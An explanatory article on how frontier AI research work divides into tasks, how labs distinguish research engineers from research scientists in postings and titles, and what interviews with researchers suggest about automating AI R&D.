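# Task inventories of frontier AI research work and the split between research engineers and research scientists

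## How AI research work is divided into tasks

A task inventory breaks a job or field of work into a list of separate tasks. Economists have long used these inventories to study how machines affect employment. More recently, researchers have made them for the technical staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These researchers want to know how much of the work of building AI systems those systems can now do.

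Two milestones in AI forecasting depend on how research work is divided into tasks. An automated research engineer is an AI system that can do the work of the lab employees who build, run and fix the systems that experiments need. An automated research scientist can also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results. Forecasters disagree about when either will arrive and where to draw the line between them.

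### The research cycle

A frontier lab's main product is a trained model, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model can write, answer questions and produce code. The lab also builds the software that serves the model to users, and it researches which changes to the data, design or training procedure would improve the next model. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, used interviews with AI researchers and engineers to describe this research as a cycle. A researcher chooses a question, plans an experiment that could answer it, writes and debugs the code, launches and monitors the run, interprets the results, and tells colleagues. The answer usually raises another question. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use much the same sequence in four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing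 the results.

Some of these steps involve more work than their names suggest. Running a small experiment may only require starting a program, but for a large one, staff have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure, and sometimes intervene during training. In Owen's account, coding includes both writing a rough first version of an idea to see whether it works at all and reworking mature code to make it faster or use less memory. Researchers follow the same cycle whether they are studying a model's design or its training data.

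Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into two broader categories, engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting them, working out what to try next). Anthropic writes that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." It uses this description to argue that AI can take over much of the work that advances the field, which gives it a reason to portray that work as routine. Still, Owen's interviewees described a similar loop two years earlier.

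To illustrate the cycle, suppose a researcher spends 100 hours replacing a language model's attention mechanism with sparse attention. Attention lets the model process each word or word-piece using information from the others, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Sparse attention uses only a chosen few of the others, which greatly reduces computation on long texts but may reduce accuracy somewhat. The hours are invented, but the task resembles a test that Owen showed to the interviewees for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a code editor and a terminal.

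| Task | Hours | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the direction | 5 | Decides that cheaper attention is worth trying ahead of other ideas |
| Planning | 10 | Picks which word-pieces to keep, what to compare against, what counts as success |
| Coding | 25 | Writes the new mechanism and fits it into the model's existing code |
| Debugging | 30 | Finds out why the program crashes or gives wrong outputs |
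| Launching and watching runs | 15 | Gets machine time, starts training, checks the logs |
| Interpreting results | 10 | Judges whether the saving is real and worth any lost accuracy |
| Communication | 5 | Discusses the work with colleagues and writes it up |

Because the total is 100, each figure is also a time share, the percentage of working hours that the task takes.

Owen stresses that the research cycle is recursive, although the table shows it as a straight line. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment sets off a small investigation of its own. For example, the new model might be less accurate than the researcher expected, either because sparse attention loses information or because there is a mistake in the code that selects the word-pieces. To find out which, the researcher sets the mechanism to keep every word-piece, which should make the new model's outputs match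 the old model's almost exactly. If they don't match, the code is wrong. The table's "debugging" row therefore includes forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and interpreting the result.

Anthropic describes a real incident of this kind, in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, the company's AI model, which tried one setting after another, traced the crash to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced it and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two to three days.

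So the hours in any such table depend on how someone keeps the log. A log that records the purpose of each hour would show 30 hours of debugging, but some of those hours would move to planning and interpreting if it recorded what the researcher was doing from moment to moment. Research taste, the skill of judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing, is also spread across the table rather than confined to the five hours at the top. Anthropic describes the daily work of research as largely a chain of decisions about the next step, and researchers make those decisions during the tasks in every row.

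### Tasks, occupations and kinds of automation

Dividing AI research into tasks, rather than asking whether AI can do a researcher's whole job, follows the usual practice of economists who study automation. Machines take over tasks, and an occupation can change a great deal in some of its tasks while others stay the same. The choice of unit also changes the estimates. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) compares two well-known ones. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and put the share of US work at high risk of automation at 47%, while Melanie Arntz and colleagues rated tasks and arrived at 9%. A job that looks automatable as a whole often contains a few tasks that a machine cannot do, which a rating of the whole job misses.

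*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review of the field, describes the procedure that most task-based studies of AI follow. Researchers start with a list of tasks, score each one for either what AI could do or how often people already use AI on it, and combine the scores into a figure for the occupation, often giving more weight to the more important tasks. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, for instance, assessed whether access to a language model would cut the time each task takes by at least half, and gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones.

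A score of that kind measures "exposure," not what happens to the worker. Owen separates three possibilities, which the 30 hours of debugging in the invented project can illustrate. In full automation, the technology does the task in place of a person, so an agent finds and fixes the bugs and the researcher spends those hours on something else. In partial automation, the technology makes the person more productive at the task. The researcher still does the debugging, but with a tool that suggests likely causes, 30 hours might become 15. In deskilling, the technology lowers the skill that the task requires, so a newcomer with the tool can fix bugs that used to need an expert, even if the job still takes 30 hours. Full and partial automation could produce the same exposure score, but they have quite different consequences for how many researchers a lab needs.

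"Deskilling" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with Owen's. A January 2026 Anthropic report on how people use Claude uses the word to describe what is left of an occupation once AI has taken some of its tasks. Travel agents are deskilled because they lose the complex planning and keep the ticket purchases and payments, while property managers are "upskilled" because they lose the bookkeeping and keep the contract negotiations. By that usage, AI that took over all the coding, debugging and monitoring of runs would upskill the researcher in the example, who would be left with choosing, planning, interpreting and talking to colleagues.

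### Why the standard database is too coarse

Most of these studies start from the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network (O\*NET), which describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks in each. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives exact counts of 923 occupations and 18,796 task requirements. Of the 19 studies that Putka and colleagues examined most closely, 16 used O\*NET data in some way.

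O\*NET OnLine's closest entry to a frontier lab's researcher is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which has "Research Scientist" among its sample job titles. The entry covers 40,300 US employees and lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Another is to design computers and the software that runs them. About half concern management, including scheduling work, setting performance standards, staffing, training subordinates, budgeting and running departments day to day. One is about keeping networks running. No task mentions experiments, datasets, bugs or training models.

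In this inventory, the 100-hour project's coding, debugging, and launching and watching of runs all fall under the first task, which therefore accounts for 70 of the 100 hours. Choosing the direction might fall under evaluating project plans for feasibility. Interpreting the results might count as logical analysis of a technical problem, or as more problem analysis, which would also put it under the first task.

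AI does not seem to help equally with all the tasks under a broad heading such as "solutions involving computer hardware and software". *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports ratings by nine of the core contributors to an open model for mathematics and search, who judged how far AI could take over 11 categories of their own work on a five-level scale. They put operational tasks such as running experiments and deployment at level 4, where AI works independently toward objectives that people have set. They put designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm at level 2, where AI carries out workflows that people have specified in advance. Nine people judging their own project is thin evidence, and another team might choose different levels, but personal differences in rating are unlikely to explain a two-level gap. A single score for the whole heading would fall somewhere in the middle and describe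 neither kind of work.

Another difficulty is that many O\*NET tasks combine several activities, so it is often unclear which part of a task a given AI tool affects, as Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where can AI be used?* For example, the network entry in the researchers' list combines maintaining hardware and software, directing security measures and monitoring availability. Cai and colleagues split the database into 15,989 "atomic" activities, each with a verb and an object. This helps with compound tasks but not much with frontier labs, because splitting the descriptions does not add the work they leave out.

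O\*NET's makers set out to cover an entire economy and began before language models existed, so none of this is a fault in O\*NET. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) acknowledges this and proposes a separate, much more detailed task list for frontier labs alone.

Putka and colleagues object that research on AI and work has become too "task-centric," a criticism that applies to any task list, however detailed. Psychologists who study job performance also count behavior that organizations rely on but that belongs to no particular task. They expect AI to affect this behavior less, which would mean that task-based studies overstate how much of a job AI can do. Similar behavior matters in AI labs. An Anthropic employee said that work there used to run on small favors, such as helping a colleague get a script running, and that each favor left the two people a little more aware of each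 other. Claude now does these favors faster. This appears in a task inventory only as a gain, because the inventory includes fixing the script but not getting to know a colleague.

### Why forecasts need a list

Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028 and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought in 2025 that one was a few years away. Neither date means much unless we know which work the system is supposed to do. Two forecasters could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2028 and still give different dates, because one expects the system to do only the 70 hours of coding, debugging and runs in the invented project and the other expects it to do all 100 hours.

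According to Epoch AI, forecasters usually extrapolate growth in computing power and in the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Both are convenient to measure, but they don't settle which research tasks AI can do. An AI that can adjust a small model may not be able to keep five projects going at once, in a million lines of code and with no clear test of success. Chan and colleagues find that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and include little on generating and ranking ideas. A forecaster with a task list can at least check which tasks a jump in a benchmark score concerns.

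Task lists have also begun to matter for disclosure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a figure for how much of the company's AI research and development is performed by AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that such a total can hide what outsiders most need to know, which is whether AI leads an entire line of research. Suppose a lab runs four projects like the invented one, and AI leads 100 of the 400 hours, meaning that it does most of the work while a person supervises. The lab would report 25% if AI led the coding in all four projects and people led everything else. It would also report 25% if AI led every task in one project, from choosing the direction to the write-up, and nothing in the other three. Only in the second case is there a line of research that no human leads. The paper therefore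 recommends that labs report on each category of task separately and flag any line of research in which AI leads them all.

A task list made today will also go out of date, both because AI will improve at the tasks and because the tasks themselves will change. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarize the main findings, which AI systems may not need if they have other ways to share results. Chan and colleagues expect that as AI does more of the work, people may spend more time verifying that it designed and ran the experiments correctly, a task missing from the 100-hour table.

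## What job titles and hiring show about engineers and scientists

A frontier lab's job posting is a small task inventory, since it lists what the new employee will do as well as what the lab wants from applicants. Several labs advertise separately for research engineers and research scientists, so comparing a lab's postings for the two roles gives a first idea of which tasks go with which title.

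### Two pairs of postings

OpenAI uses its general *Research Engineer* and *Research Scientist* postings to consider applicants for all its teams. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Strategic Bets, DeepMind* (2026) and *Research Scientist, Strategic Bets, DeepMind* are much more specific, since both jobs involve building AI systems that forecast events. The table sorts the contents of the four postings by the tasks of the research cycle. A dash means the posting does not mention the task.

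| Task | OpenAI engineer | OpenAI scientist | DeepMind engineer | DeepMind scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the direction | – | Chooses research problems and owns an agenda | – | Joins existing research efforts |
| Planning | – | Has a record of new or improved ideas | Turns hypotheses into experiments | Designs new reasoning methods with colleagues |
| Coding | Builds large systems, writes bug-free code | Fast implementations are a plus | Builds infrastructure, training pipelines and test platforms | Needs programming experience |
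| Debugging | – | – | Debugging with AI tools is a plus | – |
| Launching and watching runs | Needs experience with systems spread over many machines | Carries out long projects independently | Scales up training | – |
| Interpreting results | – | – | – | – |
| Communication | – | First-author papers count as evidence of ability | Works closely with scientists | Reports findings inside and outside the company |

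OpenAI separates research scientists from research engineers mainly by expecting only scientists to choose research problems and pursue them independently. It counts past work on fast implementations as a plus for both jobs. DeepMind separates them by what they produce, with engineers building systems and scientists developing methods. Its scientists presumably have less say over the general direction of their research than OpenAI's, because they join efforts that are already under way.

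The dashes show that postings can omit essential work. None of the four lists interpreting results as a duty, though research requires it. Debugging took 30 of the 100 hours in the invented sparse-attention project, but it appears in the postings only as something a DeepMind engineer might do with AI tools. Job postings record what employers ask for, not how employees spend their hours, and employers have little reason to advertise tedious work. Postings also don't show how much time each duty takes. Building a test platform gets one line, as does reporting findings, though the platform might take months and the report an afternoon.

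Other postings include some of the missing tasks. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Reinforcement Learning, DeepMind* (2026), a job training models by reward, requires experience with whole experiments, from setup to interpretation. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Codex* includes debugging hard model failures and turning odd model behavior into hypotheses, experiments and fixes. This engineering job covers most of the research cycle, and OpenAI wants applicants to have research taste as well as engineering skill.

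Other text in a posting may have nothing to do with the job. Both DeepMind forecasting postings describe the range of research at Google and give improving compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) for mobile platforms as one example, which seems unrelated to predicting future events. A count of tasks based on keyword searches would include a good deal of such text.

*The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) is the broadest attempt to build a task list from AI companies' public job descriptions and other material. It rates how involved each job title is in nine kinds of work. Scientists have the main responsibility for experiment design and analysis, which engineers do with the team. Scientists often delegate data processing. Proposing new algorithms is a primary task for scientists, but engineers also do it often. Piskala warns that public documents can be aspirational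 and calls the result a conceptual synthesis, so the ratings are best read as a summary of what companies say they want.

### Degrees, papers and interviews

At least at Google DeepMind, the two titles differ more in formal requirements than in duties. For the forecasting jobs, DeepMind asks engineers for a bachelor's degree and scientists for a PhD, in both cases "or equivalent practical experience." OpenAI asks for no degree in its general postings. It asks scientists for a record of new ideas, which can be projects rather than papers, and lists the same base pay range for both titles, $250,000 to $445,000. In its *Interview guide*, OpenAI describes itself as "not credential-driven," although in February 2026 it also advertised a job called *Research Scientist, PhD*.

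The phrase "or equivalent" may let in fewer people without PhDs than it appears to. In *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) wrote that they would accept scientists without a PhD who had comparable research skill, but did not expect to see such candidates in practice. As a rough test for engineers, they suggested that someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. Reproducing a paper involves coding, debugging, running experiments and checking the results against the original, but not choosing the research question.

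Coding requirements for scientists vary even within one lab. For *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind requires at least one submitted paper but only prefers two years of coding experience. For the reinforcement learning job, posted about two months later, it requires two years of experience implementing algorithms in research code.

Interviews are less well documented. OpenAI tells candidates that in engineering interviews it looks for well-designed solutions, high-quality code, good performance and thorough tests, but its guide has no matching description for research interviews. Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to Get and Ace Interviews at OpenAI* (2025) fills in a little. Engineering candidates get programming puzzles and system design questions like those at other large technology companies, sometimes with machine learning questions added, while the process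 for research candidates includes a conversation with the hiring manager about their research interests. (OpenAI has also used engineer interview questions to test its models.)

Design Gurus' *What Is the Google DeepMind Interview Process Like?* describes separate interview tracks at DeepMind. Research engineers write machine learning code and answer questions about training models across many machines. Research scientists discuss papers in depth, answer mathematical questions and talk with senior scientists. Design Gurus sells interview preparation, so it has some reason to make the tracks sound distinct. In the comments on the 2022 hiring post, Shah told a prospective scientist that there would be a coding interview for that job too. Shah could imagine hiring a scientist who did rather badly on it if their past work and other interviews showed excellent conceptual reasoning.

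Coding interviews may also be becoming less like the job. Google DeepMind asks candidates not to use AI tools in live interviews unless told otherwise, but the forecasting engineer's listed responsibilities include using AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor to speed up development. An interview under the default rule measures how well a person codes without AI tools, which is becoming a smaller part of the job.

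### One title for everyone

The two titles seem to reflect academic status as much as any division of tasks. Chip Huyen, who writes about machine learning careers, argues in *Research scientist vs. research engineer* that the distinction is mainly a product of bureaucracy. Huyen says that scientists are supposed to have more academic clout and that companies often pay them more. Huyen also points out that research scientists and research engineers were equal contributors to "Attention Is All You Need," the Google paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. OpenAI's identical pay ranges suggest that the pay gap is not universal, though actual pay could easily differ within ranges that wide.

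By 2022, DeepMind was calling the boundaries between its research and engineering jobs "blurry." Shah and Irving described a spectrum of three jobs. Scientists needed more research experience and a stronger publication record, software engineers had to be better at designing large systems that many people can work on, and research engineers came in between. Engineers who were capable of proposing and leading projects could do so, and one had recently been the last author of a paper, a position that usually goes to the project's senior member.

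Anthropic gave its research and engineering hires a single title, "Member of Technical Staff." In an earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, the company explained that machine learning had historically divided engineering from research but that the boundary "has dissolved with the advent of large models." As evidence, it said that all its papers had engineers among the authors, often as first author. OpenAI uses the same title for a similar reason. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers," according to *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, an article carried by 1001rss.

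Elon Musk ordered xAI to drop the title "researcher" and call all its technical hires engineers. His reason was accountability, according to Particle.news' *xAI Drops Researcher Title, Calls All Technical Staff Engineers*. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, objected that removing the researcher role could harm fundamental innovation. Both men evidently thought that a title affects what people do.

Engineering and research backgrounds still mattered in Anthropic's hiring after the two groups came to share a title. Anthropic reported that its candidates were "strongly bimodal" in engineering and research experience, meaning they fell into two distinct groups, on the same page where it declared the boundary between engineers and researchers dissolved. It had therefore designed its interviews around the two backgrounds, and it advised engineers to apply as engineers because they would perform much better.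 *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic's more recent careers page, keeps that advice and the statement that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering." It no longer mentions the dissolved boundary or the shared title. The company may see the work differently now, or it may only have shortened the page.

The labs' postings are equally inconsistent about separating engineers from scientists. Anthropic has advertised *Research Scientist, Interpretability* and *Research Engineer, Interpretability* as separate jobs on one team, which studies what happens inside trained models. An older version of the engineer posting lists duties ranging from making the computing cluster more reliable to designing scientific experiments. Elsewhere Anthropic combines the titles, as in *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. OpenAI does the same in *Research Engineer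 / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, for a team that works on automating OpenAI's own research. That posting gives all three roles the same list of duties, including designing tests of research judgment and maintaining the connections between models and the company's research infrastructure. DeepMind otherwise keeps the two titles apart, but its posting for *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* calls the person it wants to hire "a member of technical staff."

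The evidence about Meta is thinner and second-hand. Piskala quotes a new hire's 2025 blog post, which says that Meta hires research scientists for both research and software engineering, and that their work depends on the team. The new hire, whose job was in systems and infrastructure, had essentially a standard software engineering interview, and the job looked more like a mid-level programming position. This shows that someone with the scientist's title can be hired mainly to write software, though one person's experience isn't enough to generalize about the company. In interviews about their work, researchers describe similar mixtures of research and engineering.

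### Dividing the work by seniority

If job titles are unreliable, the two kinds of work can be defined directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them and picking the next ideas). By these definitions, 40 hours of the 100-hour project are clearly engineering, spent on coding and watching runs, and 25 are research, spent on choosing, planning and interpreting experiments. The five hours of communication fit neither definition.

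The remaining 30 hours, spent on debugging, could count as engineering or research, since Anthropic treats such work both ways. Its evidence about coding includes an engineer asking Claude to find out why an upgrade was crashing training jobs. Later, its evidence about research lists finding out why a training run kept crashing as an example of an open-ended investigation. Counting the debugging as engineering gives 70 hours of engineering and 25 of research, while counting it as research gives 40 and 55.

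Anthropic also divides work by how much of the problem someone else has already defined for the employee, which usually changes with experience. New employees carry out a task that someone else has specified. More experienced employees get a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's examples all involve building or fixing software, but the same levels apply to research. In the table, the engineering column paraphrases Anthropic's examples and the research column uses the invented project.

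| Level | Engineering | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out a specified task | Fixes a broken export button | Compares two attention mechanisms according to a written plan |
| Designs an approach to a goal | Finds out why a network slows down under heavy load | Works out how to tell whether sparse attention loses important information |
| Decides which problems matter | Chooses what the team should build next quarter | Decides whether cheaper attention is worth pursuing at all |

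How much engineering a person does can depend on their seniority as well as their title. A junior scientist may spend weeks carrying out an experiment that someone else designed, which mostly means writing code and watching runs. The scientist could therefore spend more hours on engineering than a senior engineer, who sets goals for other people.

Postings show the same range within each title. In *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*, Anthropic wants an engineer who will both identify and remove the main obstacles to building an AI scientist. Identifying them involves choosing which problem to work on, the task OpenAI uses to distinguish its scientists. DeepMind prefers but doesn't require a year of owning a research agenda for its *Frontier AI Research Scientist* job, while for another research position it requires 15 years of leading one. An outsider can't tell from these titles who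 decides what to work on, and can tell even less from "Member of Technical Staff". Mike Krieger, a cofounder of Instagram, for example, moved from chief product officer at Anthropic to a technical staff role on one of its teams.

Seniority may be a more useful division than the one between engineers and scientists for judging how much AI can do. In Anthropic's assessment, Claude could find its own method for solving an underspecified engineering problem, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. It was much weaker at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. A system with those abilities could do much of a junior scientist's work but could not replace a senior engineer. Whether it would count as an automated research engineer depends on whether the engineer's job includes deciding what to build next quarter.

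## Interviews with AI researchers

Job postings list duties but not how long each one takes, so researchers have also asked the people who do the work. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI in 2024, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. At the time, AI coding tools mostly suggested code for a person to use, so the participants described work that people still did largely by hand.

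Owen invited people who had published at leading machine learning conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, existing contacts and referrals. Three interviewees worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD. Only four had helped to develop large language models, and one of those evaluated finished models instead of training them, so the study is only partly about frontier labs.

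Each interview lasted an hour and was semi-structured, meaning the interviewer had a list of questions but could follow up on the answers. Participants described a typical day and said which of their tasks AI might take over within five years. They then judged two proposed tests for AI agents: adding sparse attention to an existing model, retraining it and measuring the result; and finding a bug caused by the timing of simultaneous operations on a graphics chip. Owen used thematic analysis, which involves labeling recurring ideas in the interviews, then rereading the material to refine the labels and identify who expressed each idea. Findings such as "six participants expected assistance rather than full automation" describe these eight people and are weak evidence of proportions in the whole field.

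### Which tasks looked easy to automate

Owen used the interviews to divide the research cycle into eight tasks and rate how hard each would be to automate. The ratings are a synthesis of what participants said, not the result of a vote.

| Task | Examples | Rating in 2024 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction, thinking of ways to improve a system | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
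| Detailed planning | Planning experiments, adapting ideas, setting priorities | Unclear | Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Prototype engineering | Writing a first working version, creating a dataset | Easier | Coding assistants seemed likely to keep improving |
| Performance engineering | Making mature code faster or fit for large-scale use | Unclear | Opinions of AI's reasoning and reliability were mixed |
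| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, fixing it | Easier | Even simple fixes help, and people can check them |
| Organizing distributed training | Allocating machines, scripting jobs, investigating network faults | Unclear | AI training data leaves out many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Checking logs, dealing with failures | Easier | Often repetitive, though mistakes may be costly |
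| Analyzing results | Judging whether results support a hypothesis, explaining a model's behavior | Harder | Needs reliable reasoning about new situations |

Six participants also discussed spending time on communication, and seven mentioned studying other people's work. Owen did not rate either activity. Most of the communication was informal talk within a project, and one participant called writing the final paper the easiest part of the job.

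Owen rated three of the five engineering tasks as easier to automate and two as unclear, so the common summary of the study, that engineering is easier to automate than research, simplifies the results. The two unclear tasks, performance engineering and organizing distributed training, are especially important at a frontier lab, where a model has to train on a very large number of machines.

Only two of the eight participants described running experiments as separate work with its own tasks. One kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs and had to consult the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned this kind of work. Another participant said much of their job was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper would never describe. An inventory based on academic papers or interviews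 with academics could easily miss these tasks. Epoch AI's 2026 list for frontier labs should reduce this problem.

### Planning is quick, engineering is slow

Owen's main finding about time is that planning is "vital but quick." Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter a lot to a project, but their descriptions suggested that these tasks take little dedicated time. One explained that a researcher who picks an unimportant topic is stuck with it for the rest of the project. All eight said that engineering and debugging were important and took a long time.

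Nobody timed this work, and the numbers come from a few individuals. When Owen asked how much it would help to have an agent that could implement and run well-defined experiments, one participant said it would automate 60% of their time. That figure is probably high for researchers in general, because this participant had recently spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention, which is almost exactly what the proposed test involved. Another participant said debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work. In the invented 100-hour project, coding and debugging take 55 hours, 30 of them for debugging. By this participant's estimate, debugging would take about 39 of the 55 hours and writing the first version about 16.

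By contrast, the participant Owen labels P8 thought the same experiment-running agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project." That is probably a few percent of the project's time. Overall, five participants expected such an agent to speed up research a great deal and three expected little effect. Those three mostly thought real research depends on harder, more open-ended implementation than the test included.

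In the full report, Owen writes that more senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved toward managing other researchers. The shorter web version, Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, emphasizes more strongly that engineering stayed central to their work. One participant said that most AI jobs combine research and engineering whatever the title, and that people who do no engineering almost always manage people who do. The job postings are consistent with this.

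### Learning by implementing

Two of Owen's participants doubted that AI could save most of researchers' hours, even if engineering takes most of those hours and AI can do it, because researchers learn about a problem by implementing their ideas. P8, who made the argument most fully, said that for something nobody has done before, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research, because the researcher needs to remember those decisions when something goes wrong.

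In the sparse attention project, for example, the plan specifies which word-pieces the model should keep, but whoever writes the code still has to decide details such as what happens near the start of a text, where there are few earlier word-pieces to choose from. If the finished model then did badly on short texts, a researcher who wrote the code would suspect that decision at once, but one who gave the coding to an agent might not know about it and could conclude that sparse attention is bad for short texts. Even if the researcher avoided that mistake, interpreting the result would take up some of the hours saved on coding.

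Many lab employees have stopped writing code. In mid-2026, Anthropic quoted an employee who had written none for about five months. According to eWeek's *‘I Don’t Write Code Anymore’* (2026), Boris Cherny, who leads the company's coding tool Claude Code, had not written any by hand for more than two months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, used to refuse even autocomplete. He now says that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that staff manage groups of coding agents, according to Hvylya's report on an interview with *MIT Technology Review*.

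These examples show that people can hand over coding, but they are weaker evidence about what the researchers still understand. Cherny builds a software product, while P8 was talking about research that nobody had done before. Willison (2026) quotes a closer match, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who describes Claude Code as something like a magic box that returns a first answer to a research question with almost no human effort. The earlier method was to put together something clumsy or ask a student to run a quick test, and look deeper only if the result was promising.

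Senior researchers have long drawn conclusions from code that somebody else wrote, so P8's argument can't be that only the person who implemented an experiment can interpret it. But a student who wrote the code can explain the choices in it. In 2024, another of Owen's participants thought AI was much worse than human engineers at explaining such choices, because its explanations had less to do with the original intention. That gap may have narrowed. Anthropic says that many of its staff, though not all, now consider Claude's code about as good as human code, and its criteria for good code include being easy for another engineer to understand.

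Two remarks also point to the problem that P8 predicted. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes a lab's warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand." Neither remark shows that the research got worse. A proper test would check whether researchers who wrote their own code explained surprising results more accurately than researchers who delegated it.

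P8's argument can also support more automation. If implementing an experiment is how a researcher comes to understand it, an agent that does the implementing may be well placed to interpret the result and choose the next experiment. In an April 2026 project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with one another. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, the agents both wrote the code and interpreted the results, without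 any person learning by implementing the experiments.

A task inventory can list coding and interpretation separately, but they may not be separable in practice. If P8 meant that researchers would have to keep writing their own code, P8 was wrong. The more modest claim, that researchers lose some understanding when they stop, is still plausible.

### If AI labor were abundant

Owen's participants mostly discussed hours of human work. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, instead covers how long research takes on the calendar, including time spent waiting for machines. It draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every employee, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give a company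 900 times as much mental labor. In this scenario, computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, with enough extra to run the copies.

The interviewers asked each person how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone, and how quickly the field would make the progress that normally takes 3, 10 or 30 years. They also asked about particular improvements, such as experiments that never have bugs. The table gives the answers most relevant to the division of tasks. The overall figures are the normal time divided by the time each researcher expected. The last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project.

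| Researcher | Overall progress | If experiments had no bugs | If experiments were better designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times faster | 30% speed-up | 15% speed-up |
| 2 | About 3 times faster | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times faster | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times faster | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times faster | 5% speed-up | 10% to 15% speed-up |

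Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as a speedup of 2 to 20 times. One person estimated 20, and nobody else went above 10. Even 20 is far smaller than a 900-fold increase in labor. Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said jobs were already queuing for machines. The invented project's 100 hours count only the time a person spends working, so they exclude the days when a model trains unattended.

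Coding limits small experiments more than large ones. According to the interviewees, writing the code takes up most of the time in a small experiment, so AI that codes quickly would let researchers run many more. Large experiments lose little time to bugs, because teams usually test the code at a smaller scale first. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 even though it works well for GPT-4.

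Four of the five expected at least as much benefit from removing bugs as from designing experiments better. This is still consistent with Owen's finding that planning is vital, because the imagined copies were only as skilled as the employees they replaced, and their designs would improve only because they had more time to think. The answers don't show how much a researcher with much better taste would be worth. One interviewee also interpreted "bug" broadly, saying it could include running an experiment correctly and then realizing that the question had been misguided, which would count as a planning mistake in most inventories.

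Because the scenario assumes that AI does everyone's job, the interviews can't show which research tasks people would keep doing longest. Forethought mentions maintaining physical infrastructure and meeting stakeholders as work that companies might not automate immediately. It found its interviewees through professional contacts and says they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid AI progress.

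### Ideas and execution

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on a larger set of interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The study lists all 11 current and former frontier lab employees as research scientists. Some of them may be engineers despite the title, and Field and colleagues may have simplified titles to protect identities, but the sample seems to contain few people whose main job was to build and run training systems.

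The questions were also quite different from Owen's. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what milestones to look for, whether companies would release such systems and what the risks were. They did not ask researchers to describe a typical day, so the study has no data on how much time they spend on each task. It is better evidence of what researchers think the hard part is.

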